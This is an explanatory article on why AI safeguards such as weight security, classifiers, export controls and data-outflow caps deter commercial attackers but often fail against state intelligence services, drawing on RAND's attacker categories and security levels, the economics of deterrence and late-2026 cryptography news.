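# AI safeguards that stop commercial attackers but fail against states

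## Safeguards, attackers and what each safeguard assumes

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from stealing an AI system, misusing it or hiding that they used it. Developers build most safeguards, and governments impose others. Many safeguards work by making an attack too expensive or too risky for what the attacker expects to gain, so the same safeguard can stop one attacker but not another.

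In May 2025 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, described more than 100 security controls around its model files, which it wrote primarily target "sophisticated non-state actors". For instance, two people must approve access to the files, and the company restricts the flow of data out of the computers that store them. A criminal group that hopes to sell a stolen model would face months of work with an uncertain result, and it could choose an easier target instead. An intelligence service that wants this particular model has less reason to give up. It can keep a hundred people on the task for a year, try to recruit an employee who has access, or work through a firm that supplies the data centre.

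### Five areas of protection

Anthropic's controls are a form of weight security, which protects a model's files against theft. Developers and governments also rely on safeguards in four other areas.

Major developers commonly run evaluations to test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and some have set thresholds beyond which they add safeguards. The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists one such threshold from March 2025, for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

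A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in AI output that a detector can find. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly shifts a language model's choice of words in a pattern that readers won't notice but software built to look for it can detect.

Controls on computing power restrict who can obtain the chips needed for advanced AI. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China.

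Developers monitor people who use their models over the internet. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that check what users type and what Claude answers, and block a narrow class of harmful information. Developers also close the accounts of people who break their rules.

### Model weights, and why a stolen copy is out of reach

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which computers adjust during training until the model performs well. The finished weights determine what the model can do. Anyone who has them can run the model without its owner's involvement.

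RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, singled out the weights for protection because they are the product of the computing power, training data and years of research that make a model expensive. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense but still needs the model's basic design, which companies find even harder to keep secret, and enough computers to run it. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

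The theft also removes most of the safeguards. The expert review *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts safeguards into four layers: changes made in training, measures applied when a company offers the model to users, monitoring after release, and the resilience of society at large. Classifiers, usage limits and account bans run on the owner's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy running on the thief's. The owner cannot see requests to that copy and has no account to close.

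When a model's weights are stolen, the only safeguards that go with them are those trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Open-weight models give a good idea of how long such safeguards last, because anyone can download the weights and be in the same technical position as a thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that malicious users can remove the safeguards of open-weight models more easily than those of closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is more optimistic about combining several methods, but says that technical safeguards in open models will resist only some degree of tampering. An owner also cannot recall a copy of the weights. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

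### Threat models and RAND's five categories

A threat model is a list of the attackers that a safeguard's designers want it to stop, with an estimate of what those attackers can do. (Developers also use the phrase for kinds of harm, such as help with biological weapons.) Under its policy of May 2025, Anthropic decides whether its security meets the standard it calls ASL-3 by asking whether its models are "highly protected against non-state attackers" who try to steal the weights. In the same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from that standard. An insider is a person with legitimate access, whether an employee, a contractor or a member of a supplier's staff. Anthropic could therefore meet its standard even if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights through an insider it had compromised.

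To compare threat models, people need a common measure of attackers. RAND built one in consultation with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It divides attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduced the definitions two years later without changing them:

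| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the operation starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with access and far fewer resources |
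| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 |

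The categories grade operations, not attackers. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most highly. The same intelligence service may therefore attack one AI company at OC4 and another at OC5, depending on how much it wants what each one has.

An OC4 operation's budget of ten million dollars leaves out much of what the attacker can use. Spread over 100 people for a year, it comes to $100,000 each, which would cover salaries and little else. The figure makes sense only because the operation starts with infrastructure that somebody paid for earlier. Unlike an OC3 attacker, an OC4 attacker also has legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, which a criminal group cannot get simply by raising its budget.

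RAND also listed 38 ways of attacking a developer and asked experts how feasible each one was for each category of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible for anyone below OC4 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. These scores are mostly judgements, and the experts agreed with one another much more about criminals than about states. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that its scores could well understate the threat. The categories are still in use despite these limits. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from AI companies, took OC5 as the attacker to plan for.

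### What a state adds

States differ from other attackers in their resources, in their power over suppliers and in their access to insiders.

Resources include time and accumulated knowledge as well as money. One example is knowledge of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Criminals also find and use individual zero-days, but RAND treats access to them at scale as a separate capability, and its experts disagreed widely about how feasible that is.

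RAND gathered a few public indications of how much governments invest:

- United States: spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents that the *Washington Post* reported, and had plans to place millions of physical and digital implants. In 2020 the Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations and a further $2.6 billion to training.
- China: Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that the country has more than 175,000 hackers.
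- North Korea: the government allegedly spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million.

These figures are old and hard to compare. The American ones come from the government's own documents and budget. Wray was speaking to the congressional committee that sets the FBI's funding, and the North Korean estimate goes back to a 2015 BBC report about a defector. As a rough comparison, the Pentagon's allocation for one year would pay for more than three OC5 operations at the maximum budget. North Korea's alleged spending would not quite pay for one, although an OC5 operation spreads its cost over several years.

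Power over suppliers matters because no AI company makes everything it uses. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier's hardware, software, data or staff. Criminal groups attempt this too, but they have to break into the supplier or deceive it. A government can order a firm on its own territory to cooperate and forbid the firm to talk about it. That government may be the developer's own. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that weights will be much harder for companies to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

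Of the advantages states have, access to insiders is the one other attackers share most. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target company, and anyone with money or a grudge can try the first two. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about the theft of research ideas (as opposed to weights), they rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. States have an edge because they employ professional recruiters and can support a recruit for years before that person has anything worth stealing.

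### State attackers, state-tolerated companies and cost-sensitive attackers

A cost-sensitive attacker, such as a criminal group or a rival firm, gives up when the expected cost of an attack exceeds the expected gain. A state attacker is a government body, or a group that works on its orders, with public funds, legal powers and little fear of prosecution. Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, names several: US Cyber Command, Israel's Unit 8200, Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, North Korea's Bureau 121 and the hacking units of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Such bodies seek gains that have little to do with sales. Thiergart and colleagues argue that once models can automate AI research, rival states will have strong incentives to acquire them or to keep others from having them.

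The state-tolerated company falls between these two. It is a private firm that acts for profit while its government knows and does not stop it. The clearest recent case concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies worded their claim about Beijing's role carefully, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" but did not allege that the government ordered them. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, rejected the accusations and called them a deliberate attempt to hurt the country's progress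 in AI. The six companies did not comment.

The same US agencies write differently when they believe a state is directing the attackers. In August 2025, CISA and its partners said "state-sponsored" hackers were responsible for a sustained campaign against critical infrastructure networks around the world.

International law draws a similar line. According to Chatham House, a state is responsible for its own organs and for groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", so providing money or suggesting targets is not enough. A government that only tolerates an act is not responsible for the act itself, though it may have a separate duty to intervene. In 2015 a group of experts convened by the United Nations agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful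 cyber acts. Most governments that have published a position regard this as binding, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not consider it customary law. The United States therefore complains about China's toleration of such acts without accepting a general legal duty that would forbid it.

The state-tolerated company is an awkward case for a safeguard. It has a budget and wants a profit, so it will respond to higher costs as any business does. But if its own government declines to prosecute, a foreign developer's legal threats will deter it much less.

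The boundaries between kinds of attackers also shift. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) proposed a spectrum of state responsibility that includes attacks governments ignore, encourage, support or conduct. In its study of Russia, Chatham House found groups that move along such a spectrum from one operation to the next, and some that occupy several positions at once, running ransomware for profit alongside political attacks. Public evidence often shows only that a group's actions suit a government, not that the government ordered them. A developer that detects an intrusion may therefore have to respond before it knows which kind of attacker it faces.

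## When raising the cost of an attack stops it, and when it does not

Economists describe the decision to attack in the same way for criminals, firms and governments. The attacker compares what an attempt would probably bring in with what it would probably cost, and goes ahead when

*pV* > *c* + *qL*

On the left, *V* is the value of success to the attacker and *p* is the chance of success. On the right, *c* is the cost of the attack, *L* is the size of the punishment and *q* is the chance of receiving it. A safeguard can deter an attack by reducing the left side or increasing the right.

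The idea that raising the cost of an attack can stop it comes from the economics of crime. In 1968 Gary Becker modelled the value of a crime as the gain from it minus the expected punishment, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance of conviction. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, built on his model to study thieves who break into computers. They assumed that these thieves will not attempt anything they expect to lose money on, and asked how much security would make theft unprofitable.

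Suppose, for illustration, that a criminal group could spend $0.5 million on an attack with a 20 per cent chance of stealing a model. It could sell the model for $5 million, but it also faces a 30 per cent chance of a punishment it would pay $3 million to avoid. Its expected gain is 0.2 × $5 million, or $1.0 million. Its expected cost is $0.5 million plus 0.3 × $3 million, or $1.4 million. The expected cost is higher than the expected gain, so the group gives up, even though the developer's defences would fail one time in five.

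### Why most possible attacks never happen

Much of everyday computer security relies on attacks costing more than they earn. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that most internet users come to no harm each year, despite their poor security habits, because mass attacks have to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

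Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, added two costs that defenders tend to forget: finding victims worth attacking, and then turning access into money. Turning access into money is harder than it looks, because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010, but its owners apparently earned only $2.7 million from it.

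Herley notes that his argument doesn't apply if the gain is unlimited or the attack costs nothing, because the attacker then has no reason to hold back and the defender has to block every possible route. A state attacking a leading AI developer is not quite in that position, but it avoids both costs Herley described. It doesn't have to search for the developer, which is famous, and it doesn't need a buyer if it wants to use the model itself.

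*This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014) makes the distinction as a joke: "Basically, you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", Mossad being Israel's foreign intelligence service. Against not-Mossad, a good password and common sense will probably do. Against Mossad, Mickens's suggestions include magical amulets and moving into a submarine. The joke has lasted because it is roughly right about ordinary people, but it leaves out how much the agency wants what the target has. An AI company's model may be worth an intelligence operation, though few people's email is.

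Defenders also weigh costs. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modelled how much a firm should spend to protect information. They showed that for two broad classes of security problem, the best amount never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an article on their model. A firm that expects to lose $100 million would spend at most about $37 million. This ceiling depends on the model's assumptions, and relaxing one of them can raise it to the whole of the expected loss. But even then, the firm counts only its own losses. If a stolen AI model helped someone build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so a sensible budget for the company could be far too small to protect everyone else.

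Spending more on defence also does not make attacks proportionately harder. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) imagined a large program with a million bugs. Paddy, an IRA member, can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for one, while Brian, who works for the British Army, has ten million hours of testing. After a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian 100,000, but the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 10 per cent. (Anderson's assumptions in fact give 10,000 bugs and 1 per cent, which strengthens his point.) Brian has to find nearly all of the bugs to stop Paddy, who needs only one that Brian missed.

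### What changes when the attacker is a state

The table takes the illustrative criminal group and changes one term at a time, leaving the other four as they were.

| Term | Criminal group | The attack pays if the term is | Why it may differ for a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V*, value of success | $5 million | above $7 million | A government can use the model for military or intelligence work |
| *p*, chance of success | 20% | above 28% | It has more staff and time, and better access to suppliers and insiders |
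| *c*, cost of this attack | $0.5 million | below $0.1 million | It already owns the tools |
| *q*, chance of punishment | 30% | below about 17% | It will not prosecute its own officers |
| *L*, size of punishment | $3 million | below about $1.7 million | Its officers can work from home, out of reach of foreign courts |

Any one of these changes is enough to reverse the decision, and several usually apply at once when the attacker is a state. If a state values success at $50 million, has a 30 per cent chance of success, spends $0.1 million on the attack and nobody faces punishment, its expected gain before costs is $15 million. To deter this attacker through cost alone, the developer would have to add almost $15 million to the cost of every attempt.

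A state can also keep trying. If it makes 40 independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent (1 − 0.95^40). RAND notes that its own feasibility scores apply to a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher if many operations are likely. Real attempts aren't independent, though. A developer that notices the first attempt may block later ones, so the true figure could be well below 87 per cent, although attackers also learn from their failures.

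Criminals can also repeat an attack, but doing so is much riskier for them. With a 30 per cent chance of punishment each time, the group in the example would have less than one chance in a million of making 40 attempts unpunished.

Defenders most easily misjudge *c*, the cost of the attack. People often measure a system's security by estimating what it would cost to break in. RAND's example is a flaw in the Chrome browser that someone estimates would cost $500,000 to buy or develop. That figure is reasonable as the total cost to a group that starts with nothing. States with a large infrastructure develop such tools routinely and use them more than once, so their marginal cost, the extra cost of one more attack, is much lower. If a state spreads the $500,000 over 20 operations, each one costs $25,000, so a developer that assumes an attack costs $500,000 may overestimate the cost to the attacker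 it fears most by a factor of 20.

### Price barriers, penalty barriers and hard limits

Safeguards can be sorted into three kinds, based on the terms of the calculation. A resource barrier makes an attack require more money, time or skill. A penalty barrier threatens the attacker with bans, lawsuits, prosecution or exposure. A hard limit rests on physics or mathematics, so spending more does not help the attacker.

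Making one method of attack more expensive does not stop attackers who can use a cheaper one. Ladish and Heim (2022), in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, judged that protecting an AI project from ordinary criminals is difficult and that protecting it from a state is extremely difficult. But two of their examples involve neither a state nor much money. In 2020 attackers manipulated a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. In 2022 the group Lapsus$ broke into the chip designer Nvidia. Teenagers probably carried out the first attack and may have carried out the second. Both companies could afford good security, so the attacks must have cost much less than the companies' budgets would suggest.

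A cap on how fast data can leave a building is one hard limit. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the hardware lets out only ten kilobytes a second, copying them all through that connection takes more than three years, whatever the attacker's budget. RAND recommends such caps for systems meant to withstand an OC4 operation, though its experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought the caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A cap also covers only the connection it is installed on, and somebody has to be able to change its settings.

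Three awkward cases show which attackers each kind of barrier stops.

The first is the state-tolerated company, such as those that US agencies accuse of distillation. It is like the criminal group in the example, but without the punishment. Its expected cost falls to $0.5 million against an expected gain of $1.0 million, so the attack is profitable. The company will still give up if the developer can raise the cost above $1.0 million, so price barriers can work where penalty barriers largely fail. Anderson compared this situation to piracy, which several European powers used as a policy tool in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Piracy remained easy until the great powers agreed to deny pirates a safe haven.

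The inequality shows whether an attack is worth its cost, not whether the attacker can afford it. A poor state may want a model badly and fear no court, yet lack the money to steal it. North Korea's alleged cyber budget is too small for a full-scale OC5 operation, but even the lowest estimate would pay for 40 OC4 operations a year, the number of attempts in the calculation above. A very high price barrier could therefore protect a developer from a poor state's most ambitious operations but not from its ordinary ones. Anderson also thought that smaller countries have more reason to attack than to defend, because they have fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to spy on.

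Wealth doesn't make an unprofitable attack worthwhile for a criminal group, even if the group can easily afford it. With $500 million in the bank, the group in the example would still expect to lose $0.4 million on the attack and would still give up. It might go ahead if it had a safe place to live or a customer willing to pay more than $7 million. If that customer is a government, the group's decision depends on what the model is worth to the government, and a safeguard designed for criminals may no longer be enough.

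### The costs that states do face

Every state cares about the resources and risks an attack involves. Skilled staff are scarce, and a team that spends a year on one AI company can't work on anything else during that time. Even the most capable states run only a few OC5 operations. Exposure can also damage a negotiation or an alliance, even if the target doesn't retaliate.

Attackers risk losing their tools each time they use them. In Schechter and Smith's model, a secret flaw is worth the expected profit from one theft divided by the chance that a single use reveals it. If each theft brings in $100,000 and each use carries a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the flaw is worth $1 million. Doubling the chance of discovery halves its value, even if nobody catches the thief. Schechter and Smith wrote about criminals, but states face a similar cost. If the $500,000 Chrome flaw has a 10 per cent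 chance of discovery at each use, the state's expected replacement cost is $50,000 per use, and the loss is greater if no replacement is available.

Detection can harm a state attacker in a way that prosecution cannot. A developer that finds an intrusion quickly and shares what it learned may deprive the attacker of a tool it planned to use against other targets. States probably lose little this way at present, since most advanced intruders remain undetected for years, according to RAND.

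Cost-based safeguards do not always fail against states, because a state compares an attack on an AI company with the other things its staff and tools could do. Raising the cost of an attack can move the company down the state's list of targets, which may be enough to protect a model of moderate interest. It is much less likely to work when the model is at the top of the list, because the state will then accept the loss of a tool, a year of staff time and some embarrassment. Some of RAND's experts thought that the measures RAND recommends against criminal groups and insiders would stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

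### Encryption, a hard limit that can move

Hard limits are attractive because they don't depend on how badly the attacker wants to succeed. The most familiar one is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Keys are commonly 128 bits long, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

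Some encryption depends on hard mathematical problems rather than on the number of keys. Websites and their visitors, for example, agree on keys using methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has proved that the problems behind these methods must be hard, and a large quantum computer could solve them. Governments have therefore been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. Most of the new standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

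In late 2026, AI systems gave two separate reasons to doubt these assumptions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by one of its models, on some kinds of lattice cryptography. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the findings do not threaten current systems, but Anthropic said they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

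The second set of findings remains secret. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But on the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. British and Australian agencies also called for a faster switch, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

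The agencies did not name the affected systems, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses about them. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken, though he added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. No official has confirmed either account, and the NSA's guidance does not say that anyone has broken the methods it tells operators to remove.

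If a weakness of this kind exists, it most helps whoever learns of it first, because they can use it while everyone else still believes the limit holds. According to Soghoian's summary, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had halted the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for resuming it, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings for the agency. The NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. Anderson described this conflict in 2001, writing that an agency that finds a flaw in Windows can report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. Any intelligence service that does both jobs faces the same temptation. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses.

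States can also benefit from a weakness that nobody has found yet. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. An intelligence service can store it for a decade at little cost, while a ransomware gang has no use for a file that it may be able to read in 2035. An executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The US standards agency NIST has since said that it will publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods.

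Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that the measure of readiness is now the ability to change algorithms quickly, not faith in any one of them. For an AI developer, that means knowing where its systems depend on a particular algorithm and planning for the possibility that a state finds a weakness in it first.

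## Protecting model weights from theft by a state

In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, RAND defined five categories of attacker and listed the measures a company would need against each.

The researchers relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats.

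The researchers sorted their 38 methods of attack, which they called attack vectors, into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual forms of access to data or networks
- physical access
- supply chains
- human intelligence

The first four categories in RAND's list cover ordinary digital security and contain only 15 of the 38 attack methods. Another seven methods involve physical access and five involve human intelligence, so a company that spends its whole security budget on better software does not address most of the methods. RAND warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

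### What only states are likely to manage

The researchers scored each method's chance of success for each category of attacker from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. Two of the human intelligence methods, for example, score 1 for a criminal syndicate (OC3), 3 for a standard state operation (OC4) and 5 for a top-priority state operation (OC5).

Eight of the methods score 1 for every attacker category up to OC3, and only OC4 or OC5 operations are likely to manage them. (A summary chart in the same study puts the number at about a dozen.) A company that plans only for criminals has little reason to defend against these eight, and RAND suspects many companies have not considered them.

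The researchers describe a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", which understates the risk. If ten criminal groups each had a 20 per cent chance, at least one would probably succeed. But the researchers also assumed that the target was an average technology company with basic protection, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights. Stealing a complete model from a well-defended company would therefore be harder than the scores indicate.

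### How protection changes from SL3 to SL5

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match the five categories of attacker, so a system at SL3 should withstand an OC3 operation. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates and strong authentication, and neither covers threats from insiders.

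| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker it should withstand | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Standard state operations (OC4) | Top-priority state operations (OC5) |
| What protects the weights at critical points | Mostly software | Hardware | Hardware that engineers have checked by mathematical proof |
| Network | A few central, restricted stores | Separate machines with a few defined connections | Complete isolation, except for special devices that serve users |
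| Outgoing data | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, as one option | About 5% a year across all connections | At most 50 GB a month in any form |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The main aim at SL3 is to give an attacker fewer ways in. The study quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Even staff with permission to use the weights cannot read them directly. They work through software that runs the model for them, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. These rules already restrict the use of popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals, because those tools need full access to the weights.

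At SL4 the most important protections move from software to hardware. Attackers can bypass a software rule once they find a flaw in the software, and RAND expects states to have many zero-days. It therefore recommends cables that can carry only a limited amount of data, logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing, and connections that run through chips with very few functions. Engineers can thoroughly check such a chip, but not a modern operating system. Experts also overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted from the rest of the machine during processing.

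Under SL4, the security team also grows to about 100 people and can veto product decisions, even for commercially important products. RAND suspected that the standard cloud services many companies rent could not meet SL4's requirements.

At SL5, the weights are isolated from every outside network, armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. If staff lose a key, they lose the data it protects, because a recovery system would give an attacker another way in. If the system breaks down, they leave it down rather than connect an outside device to repair it.

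A company that sells access to its model cannot isolate it completely. RAND proposed a sealed device that would hold the weights and answer requests but have no means of releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device, and it concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It also worded the goal of SL5 more cautiously than those of the other levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones.

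### Why layers have to fail independently

RAND calls layers of defence independent if each should remain secure even when an attacker has completely defeated all the others. Reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system.

A developer needs more layers of security against a state because a state is more likely to get through each one. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 per cent chance of theft. If the layers are independent, two are enough against an attacker with a 10 per cent chance of defeating each (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), four against an attacker with a 32 per cent chance, and eight against an attacker with a 56 per cent chance.

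This arithmetic works only if the layers fail independently. The next table assumes each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing on its own. The last column adds a 2 per cent chance that a single weakness defeats every layer.

| Layers | Chance of theft if layers fail independently | Chance of theft with a possible shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 2% |

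Going from two layers to eight cuts the risk by a factor of a million in the first system, but only from 3 to 2 per cent in the second. A developer of the second system would do better to look for the shared weakness than to add more layers.

States are also better placed than criminals to exploit a weakness shared by several layers of security, such as a common administrator or a supplier that sold a part for each layer. Two layers can therefore be independent against a criminal group but not against an intelligence service with power over their shared supplier.

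Thiergart and colleagues apply the idea to the encrypted links between buildings. Their draft standard calls for at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, a principle the NSA calls the "Rule of Two". A flaw in one manufacturer's product would not expose the data. But using two manufacturers would not protect the data if both devices use the same algorithm and somebody finds a weakness in it, the kind of discovery that worried governments in late 2026.

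### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on the rate of outgoing data sets a minimum time for copying the weights, equal to their size divided by the cap.

For this calculation, RAND advises developers to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its full size, because a less precise or incomplete copy may still work well enough to be dangerous. The table shows how much this shortens the time needed to copy a two-terabyte model.

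| Rate at which data can leave | All two terabytes | If a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10 KB per second | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |
| 3.2 KB per second (5% of the model a year) | 20 years | 2 years |

A state can wait longer than a criminal group, but it gains less the longer it waits. A model that takes six years to steal will probably be obsolete by the time the theft is complete. A wait of seven months may be acceptable, especially if the state has no comparable model of its own. The cable's physical limit on data transfer is the same in both cases, but the protection it gives depends on an estimate of how much of the model a thief needs.

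RAND's SL5 limit of 50 GB a month is less strict than it looks, because it adds up to 600 GB a year, or 30 per cent of a two-terabyte model. However, the limit also covers disks and paper, and much of the protection at SL5 comes from the several people who must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether a cap is workable, and the answer depends largely on what the model is for. A token is roughly four bytes of text, so a person who receives 100 tokens a second needs about 400 bytes a second. A cap of 10 KB per second would serve 25 such people at once, and a cap of 1 MB per second would serve 2,500. Caps this low might suit a small research team, but a chatbot with millions of users would need a much higher one, which would let a thief copy the weights out faster.

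On a busy service, a thief who used most of the allowed traffic would leave too little for customers, and the company would notice. The amount a thief can take unnoticed therefore depends on how far the traffic cap exceeds normal use.

Developers may find it easier to settle security questions for a particular building than in general. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) used a method from safety engineering to plan an AI data centre that could withstand attacks by a state. They reported that considering users' needs in context resolved some debates about security.

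Anthropic has capped the rate at which data can leave its systems. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as "preliminary" and as more unusual and experimental than the company's other controls. Anthropic did not publish the rate. The first benefit was a better understanding of how data leaves its systems, since staff had to trace those flows before they could limit them.

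Anthropic expects its limits on outbound network traffic to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before the company noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. This plan relies on detection, because the limits only slow the thief down, and security staff or automated systems then have to spot the unusual traffic and block it. Against a state that is good at staying hidden, such limits are weaker than ones that make the theft take years whether or not anyone notices. Anthropic also wrote that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits help it prepare for that.

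Limits on outgoing data cannot protect a small secret. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a valuable research idea may fit into a couple of lines of code. It could leave through even the slowest connection, or in an employee's memory. RAND has since defined a separate set of five levels for protecting such ideas and listed 44 ways of attacking them.

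### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. It began work in March 2025 and published its first draft standard a year later. The group wants leading AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features.

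Thiergart and colleagues propose one protected network inside another. The outer network has no internet connection. It can link several sites, including city offices, through encrypted lines, but every room with access must meet standards based on those for US government rooms that hold classified intelligence. These rooms normally have no windows, wireless devices are banned, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

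This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the systems that need direct access to the weights. Developers train, run and study their most sensitive models there. The enclaves run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and each must fit inside a single facility. Hardware caps how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", but they have not yet decided how low it should be. They note that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the results researchers need to take out.

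The design's first drawback is that its network has no internet connection, so a company cannot use it to serve customers online. If the company sells access to the same model, it needs another copy elsewhere, and a state could try to steal that copy instead. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a company could keep that model in an enclave and offer customers a weaker one. In 2025, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at all under SL5.

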